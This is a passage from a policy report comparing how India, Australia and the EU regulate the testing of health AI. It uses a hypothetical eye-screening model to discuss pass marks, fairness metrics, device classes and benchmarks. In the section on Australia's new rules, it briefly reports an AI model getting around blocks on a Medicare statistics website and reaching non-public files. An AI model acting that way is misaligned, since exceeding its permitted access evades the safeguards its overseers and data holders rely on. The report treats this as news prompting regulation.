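The choice between a reference standard and current best practice matters too. Suppose specialists' examinations show that 1,000 people have the disease, and general doctors looking at the same photographs as the model would detect 800 of them. A model that detects 820 does better than the doctors but still misses 18% of cases. A company could truthfully call it "better than current practice", but a ministry that wanted to find 90% of cases should still reject it.

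These details appear only in the body of the strategy. The matching recommendation, one of 32, is to develop evaluation frameworks covering "safety, fairness, usability, relevance, and accuracy", and another is for "clear metrics". The committee set no deadline for either and did not name a body to do the work.

The committee wants compliance with the metrics, if they are introduced, to determine whether a tool may enter the health system or stay in it. A developer whose model failed to comply would then lose its public customers, even if no law banned the product.

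A state government could set its own pass mark sooner. The committee recommends that public health systems tie each pilot to defined criteria for expanding, changing or ending it. For the eye model, a state could announce that it will expand the pilot only if the model detects at least 85% of cases in rural clinics. Specialists would check this by examining a random sample of the people the model clears. The state doesn't need permission to do this, and the company would know the standard before the pilot began.

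Liability is less clear. The committee wants to allocate it case by case among developers, deployers, service providers and users, starting with whether they complied with standards. Those standards do not exist yet, so the proposal currently gives hospitals' lawyers little help.

Vota (2026), in *SAHI*, a commentary for the development-technology site ICTworks, criticizes most strategies like SAHI for having "zero operational infrastructure" but considers India's different. India has built a national system of digital health records and launched BODH together with the strategy, which is more than most countries can offer. IMPRI objects that the ministry provided no clear budget, timeline or performance targets, and did not explain how it would support states with weak digital systems. Without clear targets, the ministry will not be able to tell in two years whether the strategy worked.

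### Ethics committees and the fairness standard

The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), a government body, published ethical guidelines for AI in research and healthcare in 2023. Their ten principles include autonomy, safety, data privacy, fairness and validity. The guidelines are not a statute, but they can affect developers because a hospital's ethics committee has to approve research on its patients. If the eye-screening company wanted to run a study, the committee could require it to include enough rural patients.

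The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare concedes in SAHI that many ethics committees are not equipped to judge whether data are representative, whether an evaluation method is suitable, or how a model might drift. It recommends a framework to make them "AI-ready". A hospital that buys a finished product and uses it in routine care may never submit it for ethics review at all.

Fairness has a more detailed procedure, from an unexpected source. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of India's telecom department, published a voluntary standard in 2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. The assessment has three steps:

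1. Assess the risk of bias, including which groups the system could disadvantage.
2. Choose the fairness metrics and set a threshold for each.
3. Test the system and compare the results with the thresholds.

The assessor rightly sets the threshold before the test, but the standard leaves so much to be decided in the second step that two assessors could follow it faithfully and still disagree about the same model.

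Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 people in the eye-screening test live in rural areas, and the false-alarm rate is the same for rural and urban people. The model flags 1,824 of the 8,000 urban people (22.8%) and 426 of the 2,000 rural people (21.3%). One common metric divides the lower share by the higher one, which gives 0.93. An assessor who chose this metric with a threshold of 0.8, a figure often used in employment cases, would pass the model. Another assessor might compare sensitivity and allow a gap of 10 percentage points. The model would then fail, because it detects 93% of urban cases but only 78% of rural ones.

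The second assessor has chosen better, because being flagged helps a patient who has the disease and is a nuisance to one who doesn't. Equal shares of flagged people are therefore weak evidence that the model serves both groups. A standard for eye screening could require a comparison of sensitivity, but a standard for every kind of AI can't, because a different comparison may matter more in lending or hiring.

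The AI Governance Guidelines still list fairness among the subjects that need common standards, so the government evidently doesn't regard the matter as settled. The guidelines also propose that the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a research body, draft standards, metrics and testing methods. A health standard with fixed metrics for common uses would be much more useful to a hospital than another general standard.

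### The drug regulator's rules

India's medical device law can keep a bad product off the market, which none of these documents can do. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), the national drug regulator, applies the Medical Devices Rules of 2017, made under the Drugs and Cosmetics Act of 1940. According to the slides *India* by Sahu (2026), a deputy drugs controller, the rules took effect on 1 January 2018, and devices legally count as "drugs" under the act.

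CDSCO circulated draft guidance on medical software in October 2025 and issued the final version on 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). CDSCO's final *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) covers software with a medical purpose, such as programs that check X-rays for disease or help screen for cancer. It excludes fitness apps and hospital systems that only handle appointments, records or billing. CDSCO says the guidance explains current practice and adds no "new regulatory control". A notice on the front tells readers not to use it for legal or professional purposes, so a company's lawyers must rely on the act and the rules instead.

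The rules sort devices into four classes, from A for low risk to D for high risk. For software that works on its own, the class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is for.

| Patient's condition | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output drives the next clinical step | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A |
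| Non-serious | B | A | A |

Diabetic eye disease probably counts as "serious", because timely treatment can prevent lasting harm but is not usually needed within hours. The model's purpose is harder to classify, because CDSCO puts screening software in the first column and software that triages patients or spots early signs in the second. The eye model arguably does both, so it could be class C or class B. CDSCO relies on the company's own statement of intended use, which gives the company a reason to write "triage" instead of "screening". But the regulator confirms the class itself and applies the stricter rule when more than one fits.

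The software's class also depends on who uses it. CDSCO may treat a serious condition as critical if the users have no clinical training and no specialist to support them. The eye model could therefore move up to class D in a village program run by volunteers but stay in class C in a hospital. This makes sense because a volunteer is less likely than a doctor to notice a wrong answer, but it also means that tools meant for the places with the fewest doctors could face the heaviest regulation.

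According to *India Tightens Rules on AI Health Software; Licences Now Required* (Kaur, 2026), CDSCO classified AI tools that detect or diagnose certain conditions as class C in January 2026. Developers of these tools need a manufacturing or import licence before any hospital uses them on patients. Sai Gopal (2026), in *AI health software now mandates government licence and clinical trials*, expected this to affect health-technology start-ups.

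Under CDSCO's guidance, manufacturers must also evaluate a device's performance across "relevant populations, healthcare settings, and operational environments", which again suggests comparing urban and rural clinics. After launch, they need documented procedures for detecting algorithm drift and any clinically significant decline in performance. They must validate and obtain approval for any software change that could affect safety or clinical performance. The guidance also covers algorithm change protocols, as MedTech Spectrum's *India MDSW Reference* (2026) notes. These resemble the FDA's change control plans.

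CDSCO says a device should follow Indian technical standards if they exist, international standards if they don't, and the manufacturer's own validated standards if there are neither. The guidance lists 17 standards that may apply to software. Most of them cover the company's processes, such as how it manages quality, risk, security and software updates, so a company can meet them and still have a mediocre model. If no outside standard specifies how many cases of eye disease a model may miss, the licensing authority will probably start from the manufacturer's own figure and have to judge whether it is good enough.

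This is still far stronger than SAHI, because the authority can withhold the licence a company needs before selling anything. IMPRI complains that the ministry's risk tiers and CDSCO's classes run in parallel, although it was working from the October draft. The ministry could most easily solve this by adopting CDSCO's four classes for medical software and writing its own tiers only for tools outside device law, such as those that process insurance claims.

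### How BODH tests a model

The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur built BODH with the NHA. The Tribune reports that the platform should assess a model's performance, robustness, bias and ability to work in new places before it is widely deployed.

Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* describes two ways BODH keeps records private. The first is federated learning, in which the platform sends the developer's model to where the data are, the model trains there, and only the updated model weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) come back. The second is a central test set that developers cannot see. In principle, the platform runs a developer's finished model on the hidden images, compares its answers with the correct diagnoses, and returns only the scores.

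The platform's designers call the problem they are trying to solve a "trilemma" between reliability, openness and coverage. Anyone can download an open test set, but developers can then tune their models to it, which makes the scores unreliable. A secret test at one good hospital is reliable but covers few kinds of patient. Gathering records from the whole country would improve coverage, but hospitals and patients might reasonably refuse to share them. BODH could ease all three problems if enough hospitals take part.

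The public evidence so far comes from a competition that IIT Kanpur held with the NHA and ICMR from 19 to 23 January, on what appears to be an early version of the platform (IIT Kanpur, 2026). It drew 374 registrations, 208 from individuals and 166 from teams. Participants built models to estimate bone age or detect cataracts or diabetic eye disease. The organizers tested the models against "Golden Datasets" and selected the most accurate, but IIT Kanpur's announcement doesn't include the scores.

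A competition of this kind ranks models without establishing whether any of them is good enough for patients. The winning score also tends to overstate the model's true accuracy. If 100 teams each submitted a model with a true accuracy of 85%, and the models' errors were independent, the best score on a test set of 500 images would be about 89% through luck alone. The organizers can correct for this by testing the winner again on new images, and a regulator using BODH should do the same before relying on a score.

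Three months after the launch, Rediff still described the platform as under development. Officials also linked it to AB PM-JAY, the public health insurance program, which handles nearly 40,000 claims a day across more than 1,900 treatment packages. At that volume, software that wrongly rejected 1% of claims would affect nearly 400 a day. A good benchmark is harder to build for claims than for eye disease, because experienced reviewers may disagree about the right decision.

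IMPRI found no figures on how many tools BODH had validated. It also worries that the test data will come mostly from the best-connected hospitals and regions. Ashoka University's *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat* gives an example of the risk. A team at a private hospital in South Delhi built a system to read chest X-rays that reached 95% accuracy on their test data. A rural health center in Sonipat then began using it with an older X-ray machine. The images there were grainier and badly positioned, and the patients had a different mix of lung diseases. The article does not name the system, so this is an anecdote, but the problem is common. If BODH's hidden images all came from hospitals like the one in Delhi, the system would pass BODH's test too.

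BODH would help buyers by publishing a description of the test set, which it could do without revealing any images. A buyer would want to know how many patients with the disease the set contains, which states and types of clinic the patients came from, which cameras took the photographs, and who made the reference diagnoses.

Nisheeth Srivastava, who led the work at IIT Kanpur, expects BODH to replace randomized trials as the default outside audit for health AI, in India and globally. It could be cheaper and faster, and a regulator could repeat the test after every software update, which is impractical with a trial. But a benchmark measures answers on stored data, and patients benefit only if somebody acts on those answers. If the eye model detects 900 of 1,000 cases and 60% of those patients keep their specialist appointments, 540 get a diagnosis. Improving the model so that it detects 950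 would add 30 diagnoses. Raising attendance to 80% instead, with phone calls and free transport, would add 180, but a benchmark wouldn't measure that gain. BODH could reasonably replace some early trials of accuracy, but somebody would still have to test whether the program helps patients.

### Evidence from public deployments

Indian health services already use AI on a large scale, but most published figures measure only how much it is used. Scaida BrainCT, for example, helps radiologists read brain scans. The Press Information Bureau reports that the tool has processed more than 15,000 scans at over 30 facilities and sped up radiologists' work, but does not say how often it was wrong.

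Even the counts of AI use can be unreliable. In SAHI, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare writes that more than 282 million consultations on eSanjeevani, the national telemedicine service, have used AI-generated diagnosis suggestions since April 2023. IMPRI, citing another publication by the same ministry, gives 282 million as the total number of consultations, of which about 12 million were AI-assisted. The ministry may have confused the two figures, or it may be counting every consultation in which the tool was available. Either way, these figures are a poor basis for judging how well doctors and the software work together.

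Cough Against TB is a phone-based tool that analyzes the sound of a person's cough. Health workers have used it to screen more than 160,000 people for tuberculosis of the lungs, and the ministry credits it with "improving case detection rates by 12–16 percent". If a district previously found 1,000 cases a year, that would mean another 120 to 160 people getting treatment, a substantial benefit for a tool that is probably cheap.

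The claim is hard to assess because the ministry does not explain what it compared the tool with. New tools often come with extra staff, training and attention, any of which could raise the number of cases found. More laboratory testing could also raise it, since even a tool that picked extra people at random would find some extra cases if it sent enough of them to the laboratory. If the tool flagged 10% of the 160,000 people, laboratories would have to test 16,000, and at 30% they would have to test 48,000. A randomized trial could settle the question if it counted laboratory tests as well as cases.

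IMPRI repeats a broader claim that adverse outcomes fell by 27% after the national TB program added AI tools. The same objection applies, because the program was doing many other things to reduce deaths at the time.

Better accuracy data exist for qXR, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai that looks for signs of TB in chest X-rays. NITI Aayog's *AI That Reads X-Rays In Seconds And Brings Expert Diagnosis Anywhere* presents it as a "compelling case study" of deployment at scale. Chattoraj, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing deep learning models for tuberculosis detection*, tested it on 10,000 X-rays collected at various Indian sites between April 2020 and March 2021. On digital images, its sensitivity was 84.1% and its specificity was 80.6%. WHO's latest targets for a test used alone set minimums of 90% for sensitivity, which qXR missed, and 80% for specificity, which it just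 met. The comparison is rough, because signs of TB on an X-ray are not the same as laboratory-confirmed disease.

Chattoraj and colleagues also tested qXR on smartphone photographs of X-ray films, which is useful because many small clinics have no digital equipment. They measured its performance with the AUC, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC was 0.928 on digital images and changed by about 2% to 5% on photographs, depending on the phone.

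That is encouraging, but the AUC depends only on how the software ranks images, while a clinic uses a fixed threshold. If phone photographs lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but fewer people with TB would score above the threshold. A clinic that photographs its films should ask for sensitivity and specificity at its own threshold, measured with its own model of phone. Qure.ai published the study itself, so an independent test, perhaps on BODH, would be useful.

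MadhuNetrAI, the real counterpart of the invented eye model, has less public evidence supporting it. IMPRI reports that the screening program began in December 2025 and has covered more than 7,100 patients at 38 health centers, an average of about 187 per center. That average is far too low to judge any one center, but the program as a whole could support a good test. If one in ten of these patients has the eye disease, about 710 have it, close to the number needed to estimate sensitivity to within three points. The ministry would also need specialists to examine at least a random sample of the people the software cleared.

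## Australia's voluntary guidance and binding rules

The National AI Centre's guidance covers most of the steps an Australian hospital would need to test an eye-screening tool before buying it, but the hospital would have to decide for itself how well the tool must perform to pass. The hospital can ignore the guidance, but the company selling the tool is bound by Australian medical device law, which can keep the tool off the market.

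### From eight principles to six practices

In 2019 the Australian government published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles: human, societal and environmental well-being; human-centered values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability. Most resemble the principles of WHO and India, but contestability is less often listed as a separate principle. It means that when an AI system significantly affects people, they should have a timely way to challenge its use or results. For instance, a patient whom the eye model cleared could ask for a specialist to look at the photograph.

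A phrase like "reliability and safety" gives a hospital little to act on. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 offered more practical guidance in ten "guardrails", written mainly for deployers. Companies, especially smaller ones, still wanted something shorter and easier to use, and in October 2025 the National AI Centre condensed the guardrails into six practices. The centre aligned these with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST.

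| Practice | An example of what the centre asks |
|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Name the person responsible for each AI system, including its testing |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Ask affected people about likely harms, and give them a way to contest decisions |
| Measure and manage risks | Decide which risks are acceptable, and consider what happens if the organization does not use the AI |
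| Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems that includes their acceptance criteria and test results |
| Test and monitor | Set acceptance criteria, test before deployment and track performance afterward |
| Maintain human control | Decide in advance what would justify shutting a system down, and keep an alternative ready |

The centre accepts that treating groups differently can be justified, since men and women may need different care. It calls bias "unwanted" when it leads to unfavorable treatment. The centre warns that diagnostic tools trained mostly on data from men may miss disease in women, and it asks organizations to identify how each system could affect vulnerable groups. But the practices do not specifically ask for separate test results for each group, so a hospital could discuss the effects on rural patients without learning that the eye model misses 22% of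 their cases.

The text also contains a drafting error. The item on dividing responsibilities between suppliers and buyers opens with a sentence copied from an earlier item about staff skills, then lists monitoring, human oversight and the handling of faults. The centre presumably meant that the two sides should agree who does each of these, but the wording would not help a hospital and a vendor settle which of them should have noticed model drift.

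### How "Test and monitor" works

The fifth practice is the closest to a measurable test. The right-hand column below shows how a group of regional hospitals might apply it to the eye model.

| What the centre asks | What the hospitals might do |
|---|---|
| Set acceptance criteria and a test method that suit the use, the setting and the risks | Require at least 80% sensitivity in rural clinics and 80% specificity, at the threshold the clinics will use |
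| Have someone review and approve the method and the results | Ask a committee to check that the sample includes enough rural patients |
| If the developer has already tested the system, obtain its methods and results and compare them with the criteria | Ask the company for its rural results as well as the overall 90% |
| Document the tests well enough for an outside audit | Keep a description of the patients, the threshold and every result, including the bad ones |
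| Get written authorization, with reasons, from the accountable person | Have the medical director sign or refuse |
| Track performance after deployment and plan for foreseeable problems | Have specialists examine a random sample of cleared patients every year |
| Seek independent review and audits where the risk calls for them | Have another hospital's eye specialists repeat the analysis |

Most hospitals will rely on tests that the developer has already run. The guidance is sensible here because buyers who follow it judge those tests against their own criteria instead of accepting the seller's. A developer might truthfully report 90% sensitivity and consider that sufficient, but a hospital that had already written down a criterion for rural clinics would see that the figure did not show whether the tool met it.

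Suppose the company then supplies the rural figure of 78%. That is below the hospitals' 80% criterion, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The medical director has to authorize the deployment in writing and explain the decision in light of the results, but the centre does not tell the director to refuse a system that fails. The director could sign and write that the shortfall was small. This allows for good judgement, but it also allows a director who has already promised the board a new screening program to approve the system for that reason.

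Monitoring has a similar weakness. The centre asks organizations to link their business targets to measures of how the system performs. If the hospitals' target is a shorter queue for specialists, they could meet it by raising the model's threshold until it flagged 1,500 of every 10,000 people instead of 2,250. The queue would shrink by a third, but more people with the disease would go home untreated. The hospitals would also need to track missed cases, which is why the yearly random sample matters.

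The centre reserves independent review for general-purpose systems and for uses that need "enhanced practices". Each organization identifies those uses itself, using the centre's questions about whether the system is opaque, whether it uses sensitive personal information, and whether its output significantly affects someone. The answer to all three is yes for the eye model, so it should get a review. However, the reviewer can be internal, and a hospital that answered the questions carelessly could skip the review altogether.

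### What a self-set pass mark is worth

Criteria for passing a test are hard to change afterward if they were set in advance and someone can see the original record. The centre asks organizations to record their criteria and results in their own registers, but not to publish them.

A local pass mark can also suit local conditions better than a national one. In a hypothetical remote district, 1,000 people have the eye disease. A visiting specialist examines 600 of them and detects 95% of those cases, or 570. With the model, a nurse could photograph all 1,000, and perhaps 80% of the people the model flagged would keep their appointments. To find as many cases as before, the model would need to flag at least 713 of the 1,000, a sensitivity of about 71%, since 80% of 713 is about 570. At 78%, the program would find 624 cases, so the district has a good reason to accept a model that a stricter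 pass mark would exclude.

A city hospital whose specialists already examine most patients should reject the same model if switching to it would mean finding fewer cases, as it would in the well-staffed town in the Indian example. Both decisions follow from the centre's advice to consider what would happen without the AI, and neither hospital has lowered its standards.

If a hospital reports only that a model "met the acceptance criteria", outsiders can't tell whether it did this arithmetic or picked 70% because the model was likely to reach it. They also can't compare models that passed at different hospitals. Meeting a self-set pass mark shows that an organization kept to its own standard, but someone else has to judge whether that standard was good enough. Publishing the number, the reasoning behind it and the date would make that much easier and would take almost no extra work.

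Publishing the figure would also give it some legal weight. The centre lists the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits misleading statements about a system's performance, among the laws relevant to AI. If the eye-screening company advertised 90% sensitivity to rural clinics while knowing that the rural figure was 78%, it could be breaking this law. Unfortunately, this also gives a cautious company a reason not to advertise any figure.

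### Many agree, fewer follow through

The Responsible AI Index, a survey of organizations across sectors, gives some idea of how many follow such advice. The National AI Centre reports that in the 2025 edition, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices. The index placed 12% of organizations in its "Leading" category, up four percentage points from 2024. Confidence in responsible AI fell among organizations with 20 to 99 employees, which often lack the staff for registers and review committees.

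The gap of 49 points is large enough to take seriously, and the true gap may be larger. Agreeing that AI should be fair takes no effort, and organizations describing their own practices have little reason to understate them. A company could also truthfully say that it tests its AI even if the test is poor. The improvement since 2024 is less certain. With 400 respondents in each year, for example, a rise from 8% to 12% would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The survey also covers the whole economy, so results for hospitals may be better or worse.

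These results are an argument for binding rules, since fewer than a third of organizations had voluntarily done what most said they believed in. The government had already considered such rules by then.

### The mandatory guardrails that Australia dropped

In September 2024, alongside the voluntary standard, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes them as focused on testing, transparency and accountability. Nine closely matched the voluntary guardrails. The tenth called for conformity assessments to check and certify that systems comply, replacing the voluntary guardrail on engaging with the people AI affects.

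The conformity assessment was the important difference for a measurable test, because it could have provided the check on the result that the voluntary guidance lacks. However, developers might sometimes have been allowed to assess themselves, and the guardrails would not have set a pass mark.

A Senate inquiry went further, recommending a dedicated law covering the whole economy, with a list of high-risk uses that would include general-purpose models, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. Opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds disagreed. In their *Dissenting report*, they supported rules to protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers.

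In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government dropped the mandatory guardrails. Reuters reported in *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) that the government would rely on existing laws instead. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called this "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025).

In *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources defended the decision by arguing that Australia's laws are largely technology-neutral and that existing regulators know their own sectors best. A medicines regulator, for example, understands clinical evidence better than a new AI agency would. The department also wanted to be able to respond as people learned more about what AI can and cannot do. The law firm Mallesons notes in *Australia's AI Plan* that companies also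 benefit from having less to comply with. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the law firm MinterEllison interprets the light touch as an attempt to speed up investment.

Critics replied that laws written for other purposes leave gaps. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, legal and academic experts warn that organizations remain exposed to new risks when they automate important decisions.

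Which side is right depends largely on the product. For the eye model, the guardrails would mostly have duplicated medical device law. The critics' argument is stronger for software that hospitals use to manage waiting lists or predict who will miss an appointment. No device regulator examines such software before a hospital uses it, and the general laws on the National AI Centre's list mostly help after something has gone wrong.

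For instance, a patient who loses sight because a tool wrongly cleared her might sue for negligence. She would first have to discover the error, then show that the hospital or the company had failed to take reasonable care and that earlier treatment would have helped. Without an agreed figure for sensitivity, the lawyers would also have to argue about what a reasonable hospital should have accepted. The voluntary guidance could then help her as evidence of what careful organizations do.

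Australian discrimination law has the same limit as US law, since living in a rural area is not among the protected attributes on the centre's list. The eye model's urban-rural gap might still be unlawful in parts of remote Australia where many patients are Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people.

The government held its position for several months. In its reply to the Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) again described established laws as the foundation. It had set aside A$29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but said the institute "will not be a regulator".

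### Rules for federal agencies

The government sets stricter rules for its own use of AI. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government took effect in December 2025, replacing a 2024 version. It applies to most federal departments and agencies, with exceptions for defense and intelligence work. Agencies must name accountable officials, publish a statement on how they use AI and train their staff. For uses that meet certain criteria, such as those that could cause more than minor harm or materially influence an administrative decision, they must also name an owner for each use, record it in an internal register and assess its impact.

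An outsider can easily check whether an agency has published its statement, but checking whether the agency's AI works is much harder because the agency decides what performance is acceptable and the register is internal. If a federal agency used software to find suspicious claims to Medicare, Australia's universal public health insurance scheme, the policy would require the agency to consider the risk of wrongful accusations but would not limit how many it could make.

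The policy would rarely affect the eye model, because the states and territories run Australia's public hospitals. A state can set its own rules, as New South Wales has done with an assessment framework for its agencies. The eye-screening company might face different paperwork in Sydney and Melbourne for the same product, even though device law is national.

### Medical device law

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia, including software with a medical purpose. A company must normally have its device on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before supplying it. This requirement is legally binding and applies to the eye-screening company whether or not it knows about the six practices.

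Scrutiny depends on the device's class, which runs from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. For diagnostic and screening software, the class depends on how serious the disease is and who makes the diagnosis. If diabetic eye disease counts as a serious condition, software that itself screens for it is in class IIb, or in class IIa if it only gives information to a health professional who then makes the diagnosis.

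As in India, the company's description of its product therefore matters. If a nurse sends home everyone the model clears, no doctor diagnoses those patients, so the higher class fits better, even though the company might prefer to describe the model as an aid to the doctor. Both classes require more than the company's own declaration that the product complies. The TGA can draw on assessments by comparable overseas regulators, so a company with American or European approval need not repeat the whole process.

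Australian law sets out "essential principles" that every device must meet. The device must perform as its manufacturer intends, and its benefits must outweigh its remaining risks. The manufacturer must hold clinical evidence of both. For AI, the TGA also expects information about the data used to train and test the model, and reasons to believe the results will hold for Australian patients.

That last expectation could be demanding, because a company that trained and tested its model in large American hospitals would have to explain why it should work on photographs that a nurse takes in a remote Australian clinic. A good answer would include results from such clinics, which would probably show the low rural sensitivity. The TGA could then ask for better evidence or a narrower intended use. But the essential principles set no minimum sensitivity, so the assessor must judge whether 78% is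 acceptable given the benefits of screening people who currently get no screening.

Device law already required this company to do much of what the mandatory guardrails would have required. A manufacturer has to manage risks, test its product, keep records, go through conformity assessment and watch for problems after sale. The law does less to ensure that patients know AI was involved or can easily contest its answer. The guardrails would have added most in these two areas, but a hospital can cover both itself by putting up a notice that it uses AI and giving patients a phone number to call if they want to contest a result.

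The TGA reviewed its rules for medical software and AI in 2025 and found them largely suitable, though some definitions needed clarifying. One difficulty is deciding when device law applies. The TGA does not treat an AI "scribe" that only writes up a consultation as a medical device, but a scribe that suggests a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned probably is one. A vendor could add that feature in a software update, and the clinic might not realize it was now using a device that should be on the register.

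Some decision-support software is exempt from registration even though it is a device. The conditions resemble the FDA's, and the eye model again does not qualify because it analyzes images. A program that recommends drug doses from a patient's records might qualify. It would still have to meet the essential principles, but the hospital would not have the reassurance of a register entry and would have more reason to run its own test.

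### What hospitals and clinicians should do

The health department separately reviewed whether health care law in general was adequate for AI and published the final report in July 2025. A month later, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care issued an *AI Clinical Use Guide*, which covers what clinicians should do before, during and after using an AI tool. The commission has no power to approve or ban AI products.

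A clinician can do things that the TGA can't. Before using the eye model, a doctor can check that the patient fits its intended use. For example, a model intended for adults with diabetes shouldn't be used to screen a child. During the appointment, the doctor can notice that a photograph is blurred, and afterward she can report that the model cleared patients who turned out to have the disease.

A doctor cannot measure an AI model's sensitivity because she seldom hears about the people it misses. Australian health practitioners remain professionally responsible for the care they give, whatever software they use, so they have good reason to stay alert. But a hospital can't rely on their alertness alone to detect the cases the model misses.

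From 10 December 2026, organizations covered by the Privacy Act, including some health providers, must say in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect individuals. Neely (2026) notes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that having a person review the output does not remove this duty. A private clinic that uses the eye model to decide whom to refer would probably have to disclose that use, but it would not have to disclose how often the model is wrong.

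### New rules after the Medicare breach

The government's position on mandatory rules changed during 2026, partly because of an incident in the health system. On 18 June an OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached non-public files. The government said the data were aggregated and the model obtained no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

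The government was already moving toward firmer rules. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a July speech in which the prime minister signalled plans for a framework of standards, with significant requirements for large data centers. On 20 July, the government followed with a list of consumer safety priorities. According to the Attorney-General's Department, these include a legal duty for AI companies to build in safety and address potential harm, and changes to privacy and consumer law.

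On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. The companies would have to

- keep their models secure during development and deployment,
- manage serious risks,
- allow independent evaluations,
- report incidents quickly,
- publish their safety frameworks, and
- keep up with revised standards.

The government plans a new AI regulator that could impose significant penalties, but it has not said when it will introduce the legislation. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the plan as a response to the breach. A parliamentary committee's final report later that month contained more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

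Independent evaluation closely resembles the conformity assessment that the government dropped a year earlier, but it would apply to different companies. The 2024 proposal was largely about risky uses, such as deciding who gets medical care, while the 2026 duties depend on how advanced a model is. The eye model is a small, single-purpose program, so its developer would have none of the six duties, even if the program missed many rural patients.

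The duties could still help a hospital that uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters, because the company behind the model would have to report security incidents promptly. But the hospital would need its own test for the letters, since evaluating whether a model will break into government websites doesn't measure how often it leaves out a patient's drug allergy.

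## The European Union's AI Act and medical device law

The AI Act will require the eye-screening company to set a pass mark before it tests its model. None of the other four main texts can require this. The company chooses the figure, but because the model is a medical device, an outside examiner has to accept the figure. Software that decides who receives public benefits falls under the same rules but usually doesn't need an outside examiner.

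### From seven ethical requirements to seven articles

The Act's rules for high-risk systems grew out of *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a document with no legal force. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts in 2018 to advise it on AI, and they published the guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and draw seven "requirements" from them. Most of the seven state a value without naming who must act on it, so they are closer to principles than the name suggests.

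The guidelines came with a checklist, which the experts revised after companies and other organizations tried it. The experts published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. Development teams use it to check their own work, for example by asking whether they monitor and document their system's accuracy. The checklist has no pass marks, so the eye-screening company could answer yes to that question even if its model missed half of all cases.

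The AI Act's preamble refers to the guidelines, and Articles 9 to 15 turn much of their content into legal duties. The guidelines' seven requirements don't match the seven articles one to one.

| 2019 requirement | Main articles | What the developer must now do |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Build the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 and 15 | Manage risks, test the system, and make it accurate and secure |
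| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Control the quality of the data (privacy itself stays mostly in data protection law) |
| Transparency | 12 and 13 | Make the system keep logs, and give buyers usable instructions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, with some disclosure under 13 | Look for harmful bias in the data and take steps against it |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own | Little; the Act leaves this mostly to voluntary codes |
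| Accountability | 9, 11 and 12 | Document decisions about risk, and keep a technical file |

Fairness became a weaker requirement in the AI Act, which has no separate article on it. Article 10 covers bias in data, not the errors a finished model makes. But it is broader than American or Australian discrimination law in one respect, because developers must examine their data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, whether or not those people belong to a protected group. For the eye model, this would include a shortage of rural photographs that causes it to miss rural cases.

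### Where the Act leaves out the number

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, left most of Articles 9 to 15 unchanged. Each article still uses a word or phrase where a measurable test would use a number.

| Article | Wording that leaves the figure open | What someone has to decide for the eye model |
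|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | How many missed cases are acceptable |
| 10: data | "sufficiently representative" | How many rural patients the data need |
| 11: technical documentation | Accuracy for "specific persons or groups" | Which groups to report |
| 12: logs | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" | Which events to record |
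| 13: instructions for buyers | Results for particular groups "when appropriate" | Whether hospitals see the rural figure |
| 14: human oversight | "effectively overseen" | How often a nurse should catch the model's errors |
| 15: accuracy | "appropriate level of accuracy" | Which statistic to use, and what level is enough |

Article 9 comes closer to a measurable test than Article 15, which gets most of the attention. It requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so they must set an acceptance criterion before testing. The eye-screening company might decide in advance that the whole 95% interval for sensitivity must lie above 85%. If the model then detects 900 of 1,000 cases, the interval runs from about 88% to 92% and the model passes.

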